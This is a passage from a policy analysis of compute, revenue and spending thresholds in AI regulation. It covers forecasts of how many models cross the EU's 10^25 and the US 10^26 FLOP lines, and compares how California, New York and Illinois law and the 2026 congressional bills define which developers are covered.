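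The pace may have picked up since. According to Globaïa's summary of an October 2026 analysis, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, so a regulator that tracked only compute would not have seen the change.

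### How many models cross the line

The compute used to train leading language models is growing 5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November. The largest run Epoch AI knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 50 times the EU threshold of 10^25. In September 2026 the head of Nvidia said OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). Even at the speed of Nvidia's older H100, that many chips would pass the EU threshold in about three days.

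*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will cross each threshold by the end of 2028. It assumes that the world's compute for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a detailed forecast (3.4-fold) and the historical rate (6.3-fold), with three times as much weight on the forecast. It also assumes that training released models will use 40% of that compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

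Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of it. They let the largest model's share vary between 5% and 50%, because a smaller share leaves room for more models of that size. They then drew models at random until each size class had used up its compute, and repeated the whole process 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

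| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

These are running totals, and the medians imply about 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025 and 48 in 2028. A relative threshold, which counts models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would cover a median of only 14 to 16 new models each year, with no upward trend.

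Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% ranges. They had used the same years to build the model, so this supports the method less than a test on other years would. Their data also come from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones. On the other hand, some of the models they count will never be on sale in the EU.

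Actual counts were close to the forecast at first. In April 2025 there were about 30 public models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Epoch AI's list from around the middle of that year has 33 models above 10^25 and 22 more that might be. No comparable count for late 2026 seems to be public, so nobody can yet properly check the forecast of 77. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to cross the EU line within months. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts rely on the same database.

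Even careful outsiders can disagree about which side of a threshold a model is on. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the US threshold, while *How to update if pre-training is dead* implies 3 to 6 × 10^26, well above it.

The number of companies grows more slowly than the number of models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers. *AI Act Documents*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, reports that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice was drafted on the assumption that 5 to 15 providers would be in scope. So by mid-2025 the threshold did not yet cover the whole industry, although the 12 included the oil company Aramco and the start-up Inflection, neither of them a leading developer.

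### The dispute over compute as a filter

Dean Ball, co-author of the proposal for entity-based rules, had predicted much of this in spring 2024 in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The essay starts from the fact that compute is a cost. Companies therefore already want to use less of it, and a compute threshold gives them one more reason to do so, whereas a rule based on company size works against their usual desire to grow.

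He thinks this leaves regulators with two bad choices. If they keep raising the threshold, they cover only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they leave it unchanged, much of the industry ends up under rules meant for a few. He would keep reporting requirements for the largest training runs but otherwise rely on existing law and voluntary technical standards.

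His evidence was uneven. He cited an open model from Cohere that beat the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth of the parameters, but training compute also depends on the number of tokens, so the compute saving could have been much smaller. He also doubted the value of a threshold that covers only the largest companies, arguing that they already take safety seriously. That argument is harder to accept now that OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face.

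Defenders of compute thresholds want to use them only to decide which models get tested. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from autumn 2024, proposes a two-stage system in which developers test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities, and any restrictions depend on the results. Without a first filter, the essay argues, every start-up would have to pay for expensive tests on models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. The number of users can't serve as that filter because nobody knows it until after release. To cover reasoning models like o1, lawmakers could count other kinds of compute or add a clause for models that match the capabilities of those above the threshold, though the essay admits that such a clause would be a bit of a fudge.

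Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game, because a developer who only cuts compute gets a weaker model, and that better methods erode a threshold only gradually. "Gradually" seems fair if training efficiency improves 3-fold a year, but at 10-fold, 12 months of progress equals the gap between the US and EU thresholds, and most legislatures take longer than that to amend a law.

Much of the disagreement stems from different views of what the filter is for. If it is meant to show regulators where a dangerous capability first appears, the defenders have the better case, because R1 followed o1 and Epoch AI also expects new capabilities to keep appearing among the developers that spend the most on compute. If the aim is to control a capability once it has spread, Ball is right that a compute filter won't work, and the Transformer essay explicitly sets that problem aside.

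Compute has become less precise even as an early warning. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, although some runs were far larger. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, took 3.4 × 10^25. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have fallen just below a relative threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run, though the estimate of its compute is rough.

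The usual answer is that regulators can designate models that the compute threshold misses, but Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that they will do so often. Designation is easy when a few well-known companies lead the field, but reasoning methods could let many more join them, and a regulator with few staff will tend to fall back on the threshold. The Commission is such a regulator, with 36 people in its evaluation unit.

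### Who gains from drift

The biggest developers were far above 10^25 FLOP before the EU's duties began, so drift does not change their own obligations much. They gain if the threshold stays fixed while weaker rivals grow into it, as is already happening to Mistral. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, too close to the threshold to be sure it crossed, and that Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25. Both came out in 2024, within a year of the deal on the Act. The Act presumes systemic risk in both Mistral Large 2 and Grok-3, which took about 22 times as much compute.

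Cheaper chips will push fewer entrants over a fixed compute threshold than one might expect. Epoch AI's projection assumes that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, so in three years a run of 10^25 FLOP will still cost nearly half of what it does today. Most entrants that cross the threshold will do so because they have raised more money. That money makes the burden of compliance easier to bear, though it is still heavier for them than for Google.

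A fixed threshold helps efficient entrants more than established developers. A developer like DeepSeek can come close to the leaders with less than 10^25 FLOP and avoid the extra obligations, at least until the Commission designates its model. Established developers can also keep their smaller models below the threshold, and Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were all below it. But they save less, because they still have to comply for their larger models.

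This may harm the public. In *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects any frontier capability to be widely available without restrictions in less than a year. If such a capability is dangerous, a rule that covers only its first appearance gives the authorities some time to prepare but does not stop it from spreading.

None of this looks like manipulation, since developers had ample commercial reason to adopt reasoning training and distillation, and OpenAI got no regulatory benefit from o1, which stayed above the EU line. Companies have more room to influence whether regulators respond. Bertuzzi reports that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Companies' commercial interests conflict over which way to move it. Raising it to 10^26 would free Mistral's 2024 models from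 the presumption but leave R1 uncovered, at one twenty-fifth of the threshold. Lowering it to 10^24 would cover R1 but also many weaker models, since 19 models had passed 10^24 by the end of 2023.

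## From the 2023 US executive order to state laws in California, New York and Illinois

American lawmakers have mostly set their compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. The figure first appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, and three states have since written it into law. State lawmakers argued little over this figure and bargained mostly over the dollar threshold that accompanies it, the duties that apply above each threshold, and who may change the thresholds later.

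### The executive order and SB 1047

The 2023 executive order required developers training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations to notify the federal government and share their safety test results. It set one tier of duties and had no revenue or cost threshold. The Commerce Department could revise the compute threshold.

No model on the market had reached the order's threshold, so it placed no burden on the incumbents at first. The voluntary safety commitments that seven leading companies gave the White House in July 2023 had likewise covered only models more powerful than those then available. But a threshold above existing models also suited the order's purpose of giving early warning of new capabilities. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) finds no strong technical basis for the figure, so its origin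 is about as unclear as that of the EU's 10^25. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before xAI released Grok 3, the first model known to have crossed the threshold.

Meanwhile, in February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced a much stricter bill in California, SB 1047. In its final form the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a version of such a model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations counted as a new covered model, while one fine-tuned with less counted as a derivative of the original. Developers of covered models would have had to test for catastrophic harms and guard against them, and could have been liable for damage their models caused.

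Meta, Microsoft and Google opposed the bill in long letters to lawmakers, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), and opponents argued that the cost of compliance could cripple startups. Startup groups also complained that the threshold was arbitrary and could change. Transformer's *Wiener* reports that the senator, at a town hall meeting, denied that tech giants had drafted the bill. He pointed out that the trade association TechNet opposed it, and he promised to confine it more clearly to the very largest models. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM back, and partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill.

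The bill would have imposed real costs, and most of the firms it would supposedly have protected tried to stop it. This counts against the view that incumbents want safety thresholds in order to keep entrants out.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), published by CCIA, a trade association of large technology companies, attributes the veto to his concern that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. His veto message also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones. Despite this objection to compute as a measure, he signed a bill with the same compute threshold a year later.

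### Bargaining over SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) the following June. Wiener then rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to carry out the report's recommendations. The rewritten bill relied on disclosure, requiring developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

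In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue threshold to the bill's compute threshold, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. The 2 September version set the revenue threshold at $500 million (California Legislature, 2025). Three days later, the bill changed so much that it had to return to the committee for another hearing. Each side could call two witnesses at that hearing, for two minutes each, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

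The official analysis for the hearing, by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), is unusually frank. It lists the ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The most important were these:

| Provision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue line for a "large" developer | $100 million | $500 million |
| Foundation models below the compute line | Partly covered | Excluded |
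| Changing who is in scope | Regulations by the Attorney General | Yearly advice to the Legislature |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of models used only internally | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |

These concessions helped different firms. The higher revenue threshold helped developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, but not Google or Meta. The largest developers gained most from the removal of audits, the smaller penalty and the confidentiality of internal assessments. Excluding models below the compute threshold helped any developer with an efficient or distilled model.

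Organised opposition demonstrably weakened the bill, but the $500 million figure can't be attributed to a particular company. The analysis records that the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it. It doesn't link any change to a particular group, and it notes that some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. OpenAI wrote to Newsom that AI companies should only have to comply with federal standards, according to *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, and Andreessen Horowitz suggested in a blog post that some California bills might be unconstitutional.

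The 2 September version also required operators of computing clusters to collect information about their customers, but this requirement was gone by 5 September, a change the committee's list omits. Such records could have helped the state check a developer's own account of its training compute.

Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It has two tiers.

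| Duty | Above 10^26 FLOP | Also above $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Basic report on each new model, such as its release date and intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | Yes |
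| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |

The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to the statutory text at Counsel Stack. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, that much compute itself. A firm that modifies someone else's model using little compute therefore seems to fall outside the law, whereas the EU at least has its one-third rule. A model distilled from a frontier model also falls outside the law unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

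The revenue count includes affiliates, so a developer can't avoid the stricter tier by moving its research into a subsidiary with no sales. But the count covers the previous calendar year, so a company that earns $50 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would stay in the lighter tier until January 2028, however capable its models become. Some developers also have a great deal of money but no sales. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, at $32 billion in April 2025, before it had a product.

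### New York drops distillation

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE, began as a stricter bill with a different monetary threshold. An early text from the New York State Senate defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. The definition also covered any model distilled from a frontier model. The bill's duties applied to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million and had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

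A large developer had to publish a safety protocol, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, hire an outside auditor every year and report incidents within 72 hours. It could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Courts could also disregard a corporate structure that a company had set up to avoid liability.

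The distillation clause mainly reached the smaller models that big developers distil from their own large ones, closing a gap that incumbents could use. It did not burden new entrants. If a startup spent $6 million distilling a rival's frontier model, and nothing on other models, its product would count as a frontier model, but its total spending would be far too low to make it a large developer, so it would have no obligations.

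An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed needs about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 FLOP. If cloud companies charge $2 an hour, that run costs $140 million, which is above the $100 million cost threshold, so the compute threshold determines whether the law applies. If the price falls to $1, the same run costs $70 million and is exempt, and a developer has to reach about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP before the law applies. A cost threshold in dollars thus raises the effective compute threshold as chips get cheaper. The early text had developers calculate the cost themselves, but from average published cloud prices, which outsiders can look up.

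New York's legislature passed RAISE in June 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the New York and California laws as overwhelmingly convergent. The March 2026 amendments replaced the cost floor and the distillation clause with California's wording, according to the Center for Data Innovation. They also dropped the annual audit and reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

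Legislators who wanted a single standard had an obvious reason to copy California's whole definition, and that is enough to explain why they dropped the distillation clause. The change still benefited large developers, whose distilled models were no longer covered, and rich laboratories with few sales, which escaped the heavier duties. A company that had spent $150 million on training and sold nothing would have been a large developer under the early text but is in the lighter tier under the amended one.

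### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that lawmakers modelled the bill on the California and New York laws at the urging of industry lobbyists, who wanted a de facto national standard. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

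The thresholds are again 10^26 FLOP and $500 million, and the two tiers are almost the same as California's. The Act adds a requirement that large developers pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the Act, including its duty to follow its own framework. The developer still writes that framework, and the auditor doesn't assess whether it is any good.

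The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires large developers to register from January 2027, and the state will publish a list of those that have. Outsiders will then be able to see which companies think they are in the more heavily regulated tier, which they cannot easily do in the EU. The Act's fines for breaking the safety and reporting rules apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must report a serious incident within 72 hours but faces no fine under that section if it doesn't.

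Two requirements could burden an entrant that has just passed $500 million. First, it has 90 days to hire an auditor. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors lack the technical knowledge and AI researchers lack audit experience. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objects that nobody can yet do such audits credibly. Second, large developers must share the cost of running the scheme "pro rata", but the Act doesn't say whether that means by revenue or in equal parts, which would be much harder on the smallest of them.

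Even so, the bill did not split the industry between large and small developers. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, while a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed it.

| Measure | Compute line | Money line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | None | Revoked, January 2025 |
| SB 1047 | 10^26 FLOP | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed, September 2024 |
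| SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE, early text | 10^26 FLOP, or distilled from such a model | Training cost above $100 million | Superseded |
| RAISE, amended | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | Takes effect January 2027 |
| SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | Takes effect January 2027, audits from 2028 |

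*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, treats the three laws as one model built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A December 2025 federal order meant to discourage state AI laws has not stopped the three, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, though some bills now in Congress would override them.

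### Who can move the lines

In April 2025, before the bargaining over SB 53, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) wrote in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* that updating is perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They warned that "without key champions" California's legislators would probably leave it out. They expected resistance because companies dislike surprises, legislators fear that an agency will stretch its powers, and state agencies may lack the expertise.

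Their remedies were reviews on a fixed schedule, an agency with enough staff and data, and a purpose clause to limit how far an update can go. The clause might, for instance, limit updates to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially raise a named risk. The agency could then lower the compute threshold to cover an efficient frontier model, but not to regulate ordinary chatbots.

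Five months later, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who was covered. Instead, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. Illinois provides only for a yearly report, starting in 2029, that may recommend updates. A related Illinois bill, the *AI Safety Measures Act*, would have required a state department to review the definitions, but it stalled in May 2026.

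A recommendation has no effect until a legislature passes a new bill, and every such bill reopens the bargaining of September 2025 with the same trade associations. Three states now share one definition, so the first state to change it would also break the uniformity that companies value. The EU Commission can change its threshold itself or designate a model below it, but no authority under the state laws can do either. DeepSeek-R1, which is below the states' threshold, would therefore fall outside their laws even if DeepSeek had Google's revenue.

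The opposite error, covering too much, matters less here than in Europe. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection of more than 200 notable models above 10^26 by 2030, but the revenue threshold keeps their developers out of the heavier tier until they have substantial sales. But that threshold is also fixed in dollars. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026, so a competitor with about one-ninetieth of that revenue can already be a "large" developer.

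California still has to decide some questions about which companies to cover, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53. The career moves of the report's contributors show how small the pool of experts is. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the working group behind SB 53, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, is at OpenAI. Another contributor has joined the state office that receives incident reports. These moves, all disclosed in the report, are a reason for the state to publish its recommendations and the arguments for them, though they aren't evidence that anyone shaped a threshold to suit a future employer.

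### The capture charge against Anthropic

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, and was the only major AI company to do so publicly. Anthropic (2025) called the threshold of 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point" but warned that it might not cover some powerful models. The company welcomed the exemption for startups and asked that regulators be able to update the rules.

In October David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming startups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* also reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack perplexing. Clark said Anthropic would have preferred a federal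 standard and had backed SB 53 only because none existed. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit everyone. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it".

The theory of raising rivals' costs applies only if the incumbent can meet a rule cheaply and its rivals cannot. SB 53 fits the first condition well. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill turned voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law, and Anthropic was already publishing most of what the law requires.

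The second half fails for startups. The $500 million line exempts all but the largest developers from the framework and the risk assessments, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out. A startup below 10^26 FLOP has no duties under the bill. One above it has probably spent over $100 million on a training run, so it can afford the remaining duties, such as publishing a model's release date and supported languages. Under the hypothetical compliance cost used earlier, even the full duties would take at most 1% of revenue from a company above the $500 million line. If Anthropic had wanted to burden entrants, the $100 million line, the audits and the larger fines would have served it better. It endorsed the bill after all three had been removed, and praised the exemption.

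A milder version of the charge is more plausible. Anthropic wrote that without such a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. A company that spends heavily on safety gains when its competitors must do the same. But those competitors are Google, Meta and OpenAI, which are not new entrants, and the same argument is the usual public-interest case for a common standard. Sacks was complaining about state AI bills in general, and some of those may well hurt startups, but SB 53 is a poor example.

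The concessions of September 2025 are better evidence of influence, and they weakened the rules. They resemble what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, although that standard requires repeated diversion from the public interest and this was one round of open bargaining. Wiener had good reason to settle, because the governor had vetoed his stronger bill the year before. Within a year of the concessions, however, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed mandatory audits in Illinois, so California may have conceded more than its two best-known developers required.

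## The 2026 bills in Congress: compute, revenue and research spending combined

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois sort developers by training compute and revenue. In 2026 members of Congress proposed adding a third measure, the money a company spends on developing AI. None of the federal proposals had become law by 5 December 2026.

The first was a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. The 269-page draft also covered other matters, including workforce training and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Seven weeks later, the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the draft's core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to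 *Congress moves at tech pace*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three current proposals: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act.

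| Proposal | Who evaluates the models | State frontier laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Private auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Overridden | In committee; Trahan has since revised it |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Private evaluators that certify themselves | Overridden | Company proposal; Anthropic has promised changes |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Stronger laws kept | Current |
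| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the companies | Stronger laws kept | Current discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Stronger laws kept | Current |

### Three tiers in the July text

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses compute to define a frontier developer, as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. (The bill prints the figure as "10✖26", which is 260, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives it as 10^26.) Revenue and AI spending then determine which duties a frontier developer has.

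| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation |

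The auditor of a large developer checks whether the company follows its own safety framework. An independent verification organisation has the harder job of judging whether the company's safety measures are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Fines for breaching most of these duties can reach $1 million per violation per day.

A company enters a higher tier only if it meets both the revenue and AI spending thresholds. The amounts are three-year totals, so the large tier begins at an average of about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in AI spending a year. The June draft had defined a large developer as one with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, the same threshold as SB 53, according to a Roll Call report carried by ArcaMax. In seven weeks, the sponsors cut the revenue threshold to about a thirtieth of its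 former level, so that AI spending mostly determines a company's tier.

The 36-month window moves forward on the first day of each month. A fast-growing company would therefore move up within weeks of qualifying, whereas under SB 53 it might not move up until the following January. The long window also makes it hard to avoid the threshold by postponing purchases for a year.

The totals include affiliates, so that a developer can't stay under the thresholds by splitting its sales and research between two companies. But the bill defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. That is presumably a drafting error, but it would be a serious one if it stayed in the bill, because the revenue and research spending thresholds both depend on the definition.

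The Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier developer's model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, regardless of the developer's revenue or research spending. The suspension could last up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and up to 90 days on a final one. This seems sensible, because a small company escapes most of the paperwork but the government can still stop its model in an emergency.

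But it can do so only above 10^26 operations. The revenue and spending thresholds apply only to companies that have already crossed that compute threshold, so a company that spends $10 billion on AI without crossing it has no duties under the July text. The safety framework also has to cover only a developer's "frontier" models, so the smaller models that OpenAI or Google distils from its largest ones can fall outside it, however much the company earns or spends.

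### The case for counting spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rely much less on compute. They accept proxies in general, since the law uses them all the time, but think training compute is a poor one that is getting worse. One of their examples is OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months and probably took far less than 10^26 operations to train.

They also expect trouble over what counts as training. If a run crashes and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, should the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, should all the computing it does for users count as training? Their hardest case is a covered model that discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. A legislature could decide that the successor is covered too, but it would then have to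 decide whether later successors are also covered, and how to treat discoveries that people and models made together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that these questions have answers, but each has several, so states with identical thresholds could disagree about the same model. Companies would have reason to choose the interpretation that keeps them just below the threshold, and regulators would then have to audit training records, at some expense and with little gain in safety.

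Their alternative is to regulate the company once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change quickly. Some dangers also aren't tied to any single model. For instance, a developer can let a rival government steal its algorithmic secrets or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

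Research spending is probably harder to manipulate than compute or revenue. A developer can reduce training compute by distilling a model and still have nearly the same product. It can delay revenue by giving the product away or releasing it later. But if it cuts research spending, it has fewer chips and researchers and falls behind. Investors also expect to see the spending figure, and an accountant has often checked it. The FRONTIER Act prevents one obvious manipulation by counting research spending whether the company books it as an immediate expense or spreads it over several years.

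The measure still leaves some room for judgement because the bill counts amounts "attributable to" developing, training, securing and evaluating AI. Developers use the same data centres to train models and to answer customers, and they initially decide how to divide the cost. A company with $1.2 billion in shared costs falls below the threshold if it assigns a fifth of them to serving customers. The count is also slightly unfair to entrants. A startup that rents its chips pays the cloud company's profit margin, while Google can train on its own chips at cost, so the startup records higher spending for the same research.

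A threshold based on spending alone would cover new laboratories that have a great deal of money but almost no sales. On safety grounds it should, since a company can lose control of a model it has never sold. These laboratories could also afford to comply, since the $5 million compliance bill used earlier as an illustration is 1.5% of $333 million.

The July text excludes these laboratories again because it also requires revenue. Safe Superintelligence would stay in the lightest tier until its revenue reached $50 million, however much it spent. Few other companies can spend a billion dollars on AI in three years with revenue below $50 million, so the revenue condition at this tier does little except exempt such laboratories. The sponsors may have wanted to spare young companies. Deleting the condition would cover the laboratories without adding many other firms, because the compute threshold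 already excludes banks and carmakers that spend heavily on AI but train no frontier models.

Spending and revenue thresholds both miss a small company that gets a dangerous capability cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan are mainly concerned with the first appearance of new risks, and estimate that only five to ten American firms work at the frontier. Their measure is good for that purpose, but not for controlling a capability once it has spread.

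### A threshold that can only go up

Under section 3(f) of the July text, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise but not lower the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether an increase was warranted, and publish the reasons. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

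This one-way update is hard to reconcile with the accompanying instructions. The Under Secretary must set each threshold to best cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, and must consider inflation, training costs, and advances in hardware and algorithms. Inflation is a reason to raise a threshold fixed in dollars, while better algorithms are a reason to lower one fixed in compute.

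If training efficiency triples each year, then by the first two-year review a model trained with a ninth of the threshold compute would match one trained with exactly the threshold amount when the Act passed. The Under Secretary could publish that finding but could not act on it unless Congress passed another law.

The clause would also make lobbying lopsided. A developer just above a threshold could ask the Under Secretary for relief every two years, but the Under Secretary could not grant a safety group's request for wider coverage. Neither the Under Secretary nor a successor could reverse a mistaken increase. If an Under Secretary raised the compute threshold to 10^27, for example, Grok 4 (estimated at 5 × 10^26) would fall out of scope, along with most of the industry.

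There are reasonable grounds for a clause that lets the agency raise the thresholds but not lower them. Raising a fixed compute threshold protects entrants from rules meant for the leading companies. Legislators also worry that an agency will stretch its powers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the rulemaking authority as deliberately "narrow". That worry can explain why the thresholds may never be lowered, which the stated danger cannot. Neither the bill nor the summary shows that a company asked for the clause.

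It is not clear whether Trahan's revision keeps it. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues covers evaluations, standards and enforcement, and does not mention how the thresholds would change. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act "is built to adapt as the technology changes", but the announcement names neither a threshold nor a procedure for changing one.

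### Anthropic's June framework and October draft

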